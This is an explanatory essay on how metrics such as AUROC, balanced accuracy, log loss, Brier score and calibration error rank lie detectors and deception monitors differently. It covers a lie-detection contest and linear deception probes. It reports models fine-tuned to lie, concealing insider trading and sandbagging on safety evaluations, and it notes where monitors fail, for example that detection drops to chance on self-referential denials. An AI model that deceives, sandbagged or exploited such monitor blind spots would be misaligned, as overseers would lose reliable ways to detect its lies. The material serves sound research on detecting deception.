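# How the choice of scoring rule changes conclusions in honesty and interpretability studies

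## The metrics, and four monitors they rank differently

Researchers who study honesty in language models test whether a model's statements agree with what the model takes to be true. Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it runs, to find out what information they carry and how they lead to an output. The two fields overlap a good deal, since looking inside a model is one way to learn what it takes to be true. Experiments in both usually end with a table in which a single number, called a metric, summarizes hundreds or thousands of cases. Common metrics include accuracy, AUROC, log loss, expected calibration error and the confident-error rate. They measure different things, so they can rank the same systems differently on the same results.

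A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose a coding assistant reports that all tests passed when one of them failed. The report is an honest mistake if the model misread the log, but a lie if the model registered the failure and reported success anyway. It would still be a lie if the log was faulty and every test had in fact passed, because the model believed its report was false. So a study that only checks answers against the facts measures how often a model is right. To draw conclusions about lying, researchers also need evidence of what the model believed, either from how it answers the same question in other circumstances or from its internals.

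A monitor is any system that gives a transcript or an answer a numerical score for how likely it is to be deceptive or wrong. It may be a second language model with a prompt, or a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Sometimes an internal measure such as a probe gives the right answer to a question that the model itself gets wrong. Researchers use the term hidden knowledge for information that they can read from a model's internals but that its answers do not show. Work on internals also uses the logit margin, the difference between a model's raw output values for two candidate answers, such as YES and NO, before the model converts them to probabilities. If YES and NO are the only candidates, a margin of m in favour of YES corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m), so a margin of 2 means about 88%.

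A model can also act as its own monitor by attaching a confidence to its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish between the probability a model computes for the words of its answer, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging. One of these signals can be trustworthy while another is not, so anyone making a claim about "the model's confidence" has to name the signal. A model may instead abstain, or decline to answer, with a reply such as "I don't know". Whoever designs the metric has to decide whether an abstention counts as an error, and that decision can change which model scores best when models differ in how readily they guess.

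### Metrics that count right and wrong calls

Most monitors output a number between 0 and 1. To turn the number into a decision, somebody picks a threshold, and an output above the threshold counts as a "yes": the monitor flags the transcript. Write TP for the deceptive transcripts that the monitor flags and FN for the deceptive ones it misses, FP for the honest transcripts it flags and TN for the honest ones it lets pass. Then:

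- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of deceptive transcripts that the monitor catches
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of honest transcripts that it flags by mistake
- balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)], the average of the shares of deceptive and honest transcripts that it gets right

Balanced accuracy exists because plain accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of positive cases in the data. With 5 deceptive transcripts and 195 honest ones, a monitor that never flags anything has 97.5% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the ratio of deceptive to honest transcripts, as long as the kinds of transcript within each group stay the same. Precision, the share of flags that are right, falls steeply when deception is rare.

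AUROC uses no threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area equals a probability that is easier to think about. Draw one deceptive transcript and one honest transcript at random, call their outputs p⁺ and p⁻, and ask how often the deceptive one has the higher output, with ties counting half:

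AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

An AUROC of 1 means that every deceptive transcript scores higher than every honest one, and random scores would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, it stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. Dividing every output by ten wouldn't change it either, though anyone who read the new outputs as probabilities would be badly misled.

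### Metrics for stated probabilities

In the strict statistical sense, a scoring rule is a function S(p, y) that assigns a number to one stated probability and one outcome, such as a 0.8 forecast of rain and whether it rained. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this definition and ranks forecasters by their average score over a fixed set of occasions. In the loose sense, a scoring rule is any metric that summarizes a set of results as one number. AUROC and calibration error are scoring rules only in the loose sense, because neither can be computed one case at a time.

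Two scoring rules in the strict sense turn up everywhere. With p for the stated probability of deception, and y equal to 1 for a deceptive transcript and 0 for an honest one, they are:

- Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²
- log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The log loss and the Brier score are both losses, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, with the signs reversed.) The log loss for one case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of zero gives infinity. The Brier score for one case never exceeds 1.

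The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums the squared error over all the categories of a forecast, so the error in a rain forecast is counted once for "rain" and again for "no rain". The original scale runs from 0 to 2, and for yes/no questions its values are twice the modern ones. The logarithmic rule goes back at least to *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952). Good wanted a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and noted a connection with information theory.

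Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares stated confidence with what happened. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

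A system is calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. AI developers have paid this property less attention than accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models and model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figure in any of them. (They offer the review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

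The confident-error rate is the share of cases that the system got wrong while expressing high confidence, either in words or as a score. It has no standard formula, so a reader needs to know the threshold for high confidence and the denominator. The same errors can look rare or common depending on which cases the denominator includes.

### Four monitors on the same 200 transcripts

Take 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, and four invented monitors that each use only one or two different output values.

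| Monitor | Output | Deceptive transcripts | Honest transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 96 | 4 |
| A | 0.65 | 4 | 96 |
| B | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 0.9999 | 90 | 5 |
| C | 0.0001 | 10 | 95 |
| D | 0.99 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 0.375 | 60 | 100 |

The formulas above give these results:

| Metric | A | B | C | D | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 92.5% | 70% | C |
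| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.925 | 0.70 | A |
| Recall at a false positive rate of at most 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | D |
| Log loss | 0.597 | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.531 | D |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.188 | C |
| ECE | 0.31 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.002 | B |
| Wrong outputs at 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less (share of all 200) | 2% | 0 | 7.5% | 0 | B and D |

Each of the four comes first somewhere, including B, which gives every transcript the same number.

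Monitor A has the best AUROC and, jointly with B, the worst accuracy. Of the 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, A scores the deceptive one higher in 96 × 96 = 9,216 and ties in 768. Counting each tie as half gives 9,600, an AUROC of 0.96. But both of A's output values are above 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags all 200 transcripts, including the 100 honest ones, and its accuracy is 50%. At a threshold of 0.8 it gets 96 deceptive and 96 honest transcripts right, an accuracy of 96%, which none of the other three monitors can match at any threshold. Whether it is fair to quote the 50% depends on whether the user has labelled transcripts. A user with a few hundred can find the better threshold in a minute, but a user with none has only the outputs, which rate every transcript as more likely deceptive than not.

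Monitor D does best when false alarms must be rare, as when a monitor reads a large volume of mostly honest transcripts for a small team of human reviewers. This is why some studies report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1%. D's top group holds 40 deceptive transcripts and no honest ones. A's top group holds 96 deceptive transcripts and 4 honest ones, so A must either flag nothing or have a false positive rate of at least 4%, and its recall within the 1% limit is zero. If the analyst draws a straight line between A's two operating points, as some software does, recall at 1% becomes 24% for A and 18% for C, both still below D's. With 100 honest transcripts, 1% is one transcript, so a single mislabelled case in D's top group could use up the whole allowance.

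AUROC does not show D's strength because it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and hardly anyone would accept most of those rates when running a monitor.

The confident-error rate in the last row can depend on whether the denominator is all transcripts or only confident outputs. A has 4 confident errors among 200 transcripts, or 2%, but only 100 of its outputs are confident, so 4% of those are wrong. All of C's outputs are confident, so its 15 errors give 7.5% either way. B has no confident outputs, so its rate is 0% over all transcripts and undefined over confident outputs. The rate is also easy to game. If A printed 0.89 in place of 0.95, its confident errors would drop to zero while its AUROC stayed at 0.96.

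### Why log loss and the Brier score are proper

Brier wrote in 1950 that forecasters who disliked a verification scheme could ignore it or hedge, forecasting whatever would score well instead of what they expected to happen. He also called hedging "playing the system", and he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. Statisticians now call such a score proper, a term that Gneiting and Raftery trace to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states q. A scoring rule is proper if stating q = p gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other q gives a worse one.

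For the Brier score, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't involve q, and the squared term is zero only at q = p. That is the whole proof. For log loss, the expected loss is L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with slope

L′(q) = (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]

The slope is negative for q below p and positive for q above it, so the only minimum is again at q = p.

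Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls. A forecaster who believes that a transcript is deceptive with probability 0.7 expects to be right 70% of the time whether they state 0.51 or 0.99. Gneiting and Raftery therefore list this rule, under the name of the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating which side of the threshold a case falls on, but they can misstate the probability within that side without lowering their score.

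Some natural-looking rules reward overconfidence. If the loss is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, the expected loss is p + q(1 − 2p). With p = 0.7 that is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty (q = 1). Gneiting and Raftery describe the same problem with the linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities, which is proportional to the probability density the forecaster assigned to the value that occurs. They write that this score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

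The theory spread from the weather service to other fields. During the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), it became a systematic approach to assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, and a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote the landmark 1971 paper on drawing out people's personal probabilities. In its closing section, he hoped that small or even purely symbolic payments under a proper rule would help experts to know their own opinions and to communicate them more accurately (quoted in Sono, 2006, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on that section).

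Savage also saw that a forecast can't be scored if nobody observes the outcome. If an oil company drills only where its geologist is optimistic, nobody learns whether the pessimistic forecasts were right. A deployed AI monitor has the same problem when people review only the transcripts it flags, because any score computed from those transcripts leaves out the deceptive transcripts that the monitor missed. A test set with known labels avoids this, but labeling it requires knowing which transcripts really were deceptive, which brings back the question of what the model believed.

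A strictly proper rule makes truthful reporting the best policy for a forecaster who cares about the score, but it does not detect lies. A poor score can come from an ignorant forecaster who reports sincerely or from a well-informed one who deliberately misreports its probabilities, and the average score alone is not enough to distinguish them. Winkler raised a related concern in 1969, that keeping an assessor honest and evaluating the assessor are different uses of a payoff function, and only the logarithmic function is compatible with both.

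### Why two proper rules disagree about C and D

C does far better than D on the Brier score (0.075 against 0.188) but worse on log loss (0.691 against 0.531), where it barely beats the uninformative B. Both rules are strictly proper, so propriety is not a reason to choose one over the other.

C makes 15 errors, and in each it gave the true answer a probability of 0.0001. The Brier penalty for each error is almost exactly 1, the maximum. The log loss penalty is 9.21, and those 15 transcripts account for practically all of C's total. If C's outputs had been 0.999 and 0.001, its log loss would have been 0.519, better than D's. With 0.999999 and 0.000001 it would have been 1.04, far worse than B's. The Brier score is 0.075 in all three versions. An analyst who clips all outputs to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before computing log loss, to avoid infinities, would report 0.355 for C and rank it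 first by a clear margin. So a preprocessing choice that a paper may mention only in a footnote, or not at all, can decide the ranking.

A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Schervish (1989) explains the disagreement. A user who loses 1 − t by missing a deceptive transcript and t by flagging an honest one should flag whenever the probability of deception exceeds t. Different users have different values of t, depending on how they weigh a miss against a false alarm. The Brier score is the total of these users' losses from t = 0 to t = 1, with equal weight on each user (up to a constant factor). Log loss is the total when each user has a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 10,000 at t = 0.0001. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 puts all the weight on the user at t = 0.5.

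Whether a user should prefer C or D depends on t. At t = 0.5, the user loses 7.5 with C and 30 with D. At t = 0.95, where a false alarm is nineteen times as bad as a miss, the user loses 5.25 with C, mostly because of the 5 honest transcripts it flags, and 3 with D. C is better for every user with t between about 0.095 and 0.909. D is better outside that band, until t is so close to 0 or 1 that both monitors lead to the same decisions. The band covers most of the scale, so C does better overall when all users count equally, but log loss gives users near the ends enough weight to reverse the result.

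Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, which is appropriate if people will act on a monitor's output without checking it. An output of 0.9999 means that at most one such transcript in ten thousand should be honest, but 5 of C's 95 were. However, 200 transcripts are far too few to distinguish a well-founded 0.999 from a well-founded 0.9999, and under log loss that difference decides whether C beats D. Savage doubted that experts could give meaningful odds of one in a million even with money at stake, and the same doubt seems reasonable for the fourth nine in a neural network's output. The Brier score is a better match where the damage from a single error is limited.

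### Calibration and discrimination

Monitor B has a perfect ECE because it outputs 0.5 every time and half of the transcripts are deceptive, but its output carries no information about which ones are. At any base rate, a monitor that gives the overall frequency for every case has a calibration error of zero. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, gives this as the reason ECE alone can mislead, and also reports the Brier score and AUROC. Foster and Hart object more strongly in *Calibeating*, arguing that anyone can make a calibration score arbitrarily small, with or without expertise. They would test forecasters by the Brier score instead.

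The Brier score resists the trick because it contains a second quantity besides calibration. Group the cases by the stated probability q, and let f be the observed frequency of deception in a group. The identity from the proof of propriety applies again, with f in place of the forecaster's belief: the average squared error within the group is (q − f)² + f(1 − f). Averaging over the groups, and writing f̄ for the base rate, gives

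Brier score = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄)

The first term is a calibration error like ECE, except that it squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute size. The second is discrimination, which measures how much the outcome rate differs between groups. It is subtracted because more discrimination is better. The third depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every monitor on the same data. Meteorologists usually call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls the first two calibration and discrimination, and attributes the decomposition to Murphy (1973). Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every proper score splits in a similar way, so log loss also has calibration and discrimination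 terms.

| Monitor | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.181 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.00002 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

A discriminates best of the four monitors but has by far the worst calibration. Nearly all of its calibration error comes from the 100 transcripts to which it assigns 0.65, of which only 4 are deceptive. Replacing 0.95 with 0.96 and 0.65 with 0.04, the frequencies that actually occurred, lowers A's Brier score to 0.038 and its log loss to 0.168, better than any of the others. The same correction lowers C's scores only to 0.069 and 0.263. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, note that a statistician can always correct reliability after the fact, but that no such correction improves resolution. In practice,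 one would fit the correction on some transcripts and test it on others, and it holds only while the mix of transcripts stays roughly the same.

Recalibration also makes the terms easy to compute. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses them as differences between the Brier scores of three forecasts: the original, the recalibrated one and the constant base rate. For A, these scores are 0.2245, 0.0384 and 0.25, so the calibration error is 0.2245 − 0.0384 ≈ 0.186 and the discrimination is 0.25 − 0.0384 ≈ 0.212.

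Brier had already made part of this point. If it rains on 3 days out of 10, a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by forecasting 0.3 every day, which scores 0.42 on the doubled scale. The ten actual forecasts in Brier's example scored 0.19. Brier adds that a good match between stated and observed probabilities is therefore not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often they approach 0 or 1.

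Training can produce something close to monitor B. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a reward that added a Brier penalty on its stated confidence to the usual reward for correct answers. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. Nearly all the model's stated confidences were initially at a few high values. Training shifted the model among those values until they matched its average accuracy, but did not teach it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This happened even though the Brier score is a proper rule, because propriety only determines where the optimum lies, and a model that rarely samples a low confidence during training has little chance to learn when to use one.

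ECE depends on how the outputs are binned. The values above use a separate bin for each distinct output of a monitor. If all of C's outputs were put in one bin, their average would be 0.475 against a frequency of 0.5, and C's ECE would drop from 0.075 to 0.025 because overconfidence in one direction partly cancels overconfidence in the other. Splitting the Brier score into its parts also requires bins when a monitor uses many different values, and the estimates of those parts are then biased.

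Comparing scores across datasets can also mislead. On data where 5% of the transcripts are deceptive, a constant forecast of 0.05 has a Brier score of 0.0475. That looks better than C's 0.075, but only because the base-rate term is so small. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. The usual remedy is to rescale each score against a baseline such as the constant forecast. The rescaled score is generally no longer proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

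Reversing the scores also leaves discrimination in this sense unchanged. Savage imagines a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. This expert's forecasts are disastrous if taken at face value, but as useful as an omniscient expert's to anyone who knows to reverse them. A monitor that gave 0.01 to every deceptive transcript and 0.99 to every honest one would have a discrimination of 0.25, the highest possible on this data, with a Brier score of 0.98 and an AUROC of 0. Its user would have to see some outcomes to find out that the scores need reversing.

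## A lie-detection contest that changed its metric

Monitor A in the constructed example ranked the transcripts almost perfectly but still flagged every one of them, because its threshold was in the wrong place. Several real lie detectors had a similar problem in July 2026, in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. Cadenza Labs, a lie-detection research group, organized the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which lets outside researchers run experiments on the internals of large models. The public leaderboard ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks, then switched to AUROC.

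Most of the public detail comes from a contestant, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose team led both leaderboards for most of the month. It published a long account with a table of scores under both metrics.

### What the teams had to detect

*Red Team* (2026), the call for datasets from the contest's organizers, Cadenza Labs, also defines a lie by what the model believes. Dataset builders establish what a model believes by questioning it without any pressure to lie and looking for consistent answers. EleutherAI objects that this definition leaves out the intention to mislead. In Liars' Bench, the earlier dataset that the contest built on, one reply labelled as a lie says that Ankara is in Turkey, then says that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. A detector that doesn't flag such a reply loses points under either metric.

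The contest had two tracks. Black-box detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model further and consult a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. White-box detectors could also use the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The suspects came from three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters) and included versions the organizers had fine-tuned to lie in different styles. Teams tested their entries on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, whose contents they could not see.

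For each transcript a detector had to return a number and a yes-or-no decision. AUROC uses the number, while balanced accuracy needs only the decision. The two metrics are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Suppose a detector outputs only 0 or 1, with recall r and false positive rate f. A random lie outranks a random honest transcript with probability r(1 − f), and they tie with probability rf + (1 − r)(1 − f). Counting ties as half gives

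AUROC = r(1 − f) + ½[rf + (1 − r)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + r − f)

which is balanced accuracy. So a detector's balanced accuracy is the AUROC of its decisions, and the difference between the two metrics is the change that comes from replacing its numbers with decisions.

EleutherAI gives no reason for the switch. *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), Cadenza Labs' announcement of the contest, had named average AUROC across hidden test sets as the ranking criterion before the start, so the switch made the leaderboard use the same metric as the final ranking. The organizers had not released the final results when EleutherAI wrote. On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the validation sets, with AUROCs of roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

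### The baselines under both metrics

The organizers supplied baseline detectors. In the judge baseline, a language model reads the transcript and rates it. The unrelated-questions baseline classifies the pattern of the suspect's answers to a fixed list of irrelevant yes/no questions. The did-you-lie probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the suspect's activations as it answers that question. The table averages the scores over the three model families.

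| Detector | Iris AUROC | Iris balanced acc. | Notus AUROC | Notus balanced acc. | Mean AUROC | Mean balanced acc. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge (black-box) | 0.961 | 0.821 | 0.556 | 0.541 | 0.758 | 0.681 |
| Unrelated questions (black-box) | 0.587 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.523 | 0.567 | 0.512 |
| Self-evaluation (black-box) | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.524 | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Mean probe (white-box) | 0.746 | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.644 | 0.538 |
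| Follow-up probe (white-box) | 0.740 | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.632 | 0.555 |
| Did-you-lie probe (white-box) | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.501 | 0.565 | 0.502 |
| Contestants' final entry (black-box) | 0.966 | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.926 | 0.832 |
| Contestants' final entry (white-box) | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 0.945 | 0.890 |

On Notus, the judge baseline is close to chance under both metrics. On Iris, its AUROC is 0.961, and EleutherAI argues that a baseline this strong has plausibly solved the set, so good results on that set are less meaningful. But its balanced accuracy on Iris is 0.821, so if lies and honest replies are equally common, it misclassified about 18% of the transcripts.

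Only two of the six baselines swap ranks between the two metrics. The mean probe has the higher mean AUROC (0.644 against 0.632), and the follow-up probe has the higher mean balanced accuracy (0.555 against 0.538). The follow-up probe's lead comes from one of the six combinations of model and dataset, Qwen on Iris, where its balanced accuracy is 0.818 against the mean probe's 0.635. Over the other five, it averages 0.503 and the mean probe 0.518. The AUROC difference is too small to mean much. With 400 transcripts per combination, half of them lies, chance alone moves an uninformative detector's AUROC by about 0.03 in one combination and by about 0.012 in an average of six, which is as large as the difference between the probes. For auditing Qwen on material like Iris, the follow-up probe is the better choice under either metric, since its AUROC there is also higher (0.989 against 0.950).

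The metric matters more for the organizers' question of how much white-box access adds. Overall, EleutherAI's final white-box entry beats its final black-box entry by 0.019 in AUROC and 0.058 in balanced accuracy. For Nemotron on Notus, the white-box entry has a lower AUROC (0.905 against 0.923) but a higher balanced accuracy (0.850 against 0.762). Neither overall gain cleanly measures what the internals contribute, because the white-box entry adds two signals to the black-box method and the team had little reason to tune its thresholds after week three.

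### How much a better threshold could recover

AUROC puts a floor under the balanced accuracy that a detector could reach with a well-placed threshold. Let J be the largest difference between recall and false positive rate at any threshold. The curve of recall against false positive rate then never rises above the line recall = false positive rate + J, so the area under it is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. The best balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, and rearranging gives

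best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(1 − AUROC)/2]

Some of the baselines fell far short of this floor on Iris:

| Detector and suspect model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy in the contest | Floor for the best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, Gemma | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.840 |
| Mean probe, Qwen | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.842 |
| Follow-up probe, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| Follow-up probe, Gemma | 0.753 | 0.505 | 0.649 |
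| Did-you-lie probe, Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.730 |

With an average AUROC of 0.961, the judge baseline's accuracy at the best threshold would be at least 0.86. It would be about 0.89 if the judge's scores for lies and for honest replies followed bell curves of equal width. Roughly half of the difference between 0.961 and 0.821 would then come from a badly placed threshold, and the other half would remain even at the best one. The judge would still get about one transcript in nine wrong, which makes it a strong baseline with room for improvement, and the contestants' white-box entry reached 0.946.

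On Iris, the did-you-lie probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.500 for both Qwen and Gemma, the same as a detector that flags everything or nothing, but its AUROC differs widely between the two models. For Qwen it is 0.854, so the probe's scores carried a useful signal that was lost at the chosen threshold. For Gemma it is 0.338, which means the probe tended to give honest replies higher scores than lies, and moving the threshold would not have helped unless someone had also reversed the scores. Reversing them for Gemma in general would be a mistake, because on Notus the same probe has an AUROC of 0.705 for Gemma, again with a balanced accuracy of 0.500. With 400 transcripts, both 0.338 and 0.705 are much too far from 0.5 to be chance.

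### Should the threshold count?

A detector in use has to produce a decision about each transcript. A person reads the flagged transcripts or a system blocks them, and neither can act on an AUROC. A team that submits a decision with each score also has to choose its threshold before seeing the labels, as a real user would. Another entry, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, stores its fixed operating threshold in the same file as the probe.

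Cooney and colleagues made balanced accuracy their main metric when they tested detectors on models they had trained to lie. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, without using any labelled lies. The did-you-lie probe and an older type, the Apollo probe, tied at a median AUROC of 0.75, but their median balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.52 respectively. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the did-you-lie probe retained the most signal of the detectors that do not use the model's written reasoning. By AUROC, however, the two probes retained the same amount of signal. The did-you-lie probe was better at keeping a usable threshold in an unfamiliar setting, which helps users without labelled lies but is a different finding from retaining more signal. They justify balanced accuracy by saying that it does not depend on the proportion of lies in the data, but AUROC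 doesn't either, so this is no reason to prefer balanced accuracy.

The detectors' thresholds also fit the metric poorly. A detector that keeps false alarms at 1% and catches 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to chance, because the metric weights the two error rates equally. The detector may still be working as intended, since recall at a low false positive rate is a goal in its own right.

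The case for AUROC is that labelled transcripts from the right setting can repair a bad threshold, as they would for monitor A, whereas a poor ordering usually calls for a better detector. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used AUROC instead of accuracy because accuracy depends on a threshold that may be badly placed if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. That choice seems right for research on whether a signal exists at all. A contest scored on decisions could have ranked the mean probe, which scored 0.950 on Qwen, below a much less informative detector that happened to have a better threshold.

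However, averaging AUROCs across datasets assumes that the threshold can be set separately for each one. Suppose that a detector gives lies 0.4 and honest replies 0.2 in one dataset, and lies 0.8 and honest replies 0.6 in another. Its AUROC is 1 in both, and so is the average. But a single threshold for both datasets can at best catch half the lies with no false alarms, or all the lies while flagging half the honest replies. Either choice gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. This can happen in practice. A blogger who retested the unrelated-questions detector in *my first post* (2024) found that each language model needed a vastly different threshold. A user who knows which model wrote a transcript can use a separate threshold for each model, but a shift between kinds of conversation is harder to correct because the user may not know which kind they are looking at.

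Labels from the right setting may also be hard to get. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model check their candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed, and they write that even their best labels are difficult to trust. Purely random label errors would do little harm, because they shrink the measured difference between recall and false positive rate by the same factor at every threshold. The best threshold stays the same, although finding it takes more transcripts. But the label changes were concentrated in cases of sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards the user's opinion. A threshold fitted to the original labels would have been partly tuned to detect changed answers, some of which were just random variation.

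### Identical replies that judges could still classify

A high score under either metric leaves open what the detector picked up. EleutherAI tested this with replies that contain no evidence at all. The team asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. It then attached the same reply to all 120: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Under the contest's definition, the reply is a lie for the questions Gemma could answer and honest for the others. (Gemma never wrote these replies, so the experiment tests the judges and not Gemma's honesty.)

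Three judge models from different families reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew, which can work because language models learn from much the same text. Qwen 3.5 9B's success or failure at answering a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, at least as well as the judges did. When the team compared only cases in which the judge's knowledge was the same, they could no longer distinguish the judge's remaining success from chance.

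The team's contest entry relies on the same overlap. It first hides the suspect's reply and has the judge answer the question itself, then asks the judge whether the reply is deceptive. This works well for lies about capitals and chemical elements, which fill much of the contest's development data. It helps little with lies about things only the suspect could know, such as its own aims. When EleutherAI tried denials in which the model spoke about itself, with no outside fact to check, detection fell to chance.

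## Deception probes when deception is rare

When a model lies about something only it could know, the transcript can't be checked against outside facts, so researchers have looked for signs of the lie in the model's activations. Much of the recent work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model. They tested the probes in settings where the model behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. The probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of chat replies unrelated to deception.

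A probe with these results could still be wrong most of the times it flags something if deception is rare, because none of these figures depends on how common deception is. The metrics in the lie-detection contest didn't depend on it either, before or after the switch to AUROC.

### Where the 1% comes from

Researchers trained the probes on two kinds of data. One consists of replies to simple role-playing scenarios. The other pairs opposite instructions with the same reply, a procedure that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. In both cases, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They then fit a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction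 the model received. They leave out the last few tokens (word pieces) of the statement, so the regression can't simply learn whether the finished sentence is true. Neither kind of data involves insider trading or sandbagging, so good results on those tests mean that the probe learned something that carries over to situations it wasn't trained on.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and later Cooney and colleagues, set the threshold on ordinary chat. If a user's honest traffic resembles that chat, the probe should flag about 1% of it.

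The threshold does not guarantee that honest replies will go unflagged in settings where deception is possible. The probe's developers noticed that it scores ordinary chat far lower than such replies, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions to train a probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and their probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

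AUROC puts only a loose limit on this problem. Let r be the recall at the chosen threshold, and f the share of honest replies from the same setting that score above it. In a fraction f(1 − r) of all pairs, the honest reply is above the threshold and the deceptive one below it, so the probe ranks them wrongly. Hence

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − r)

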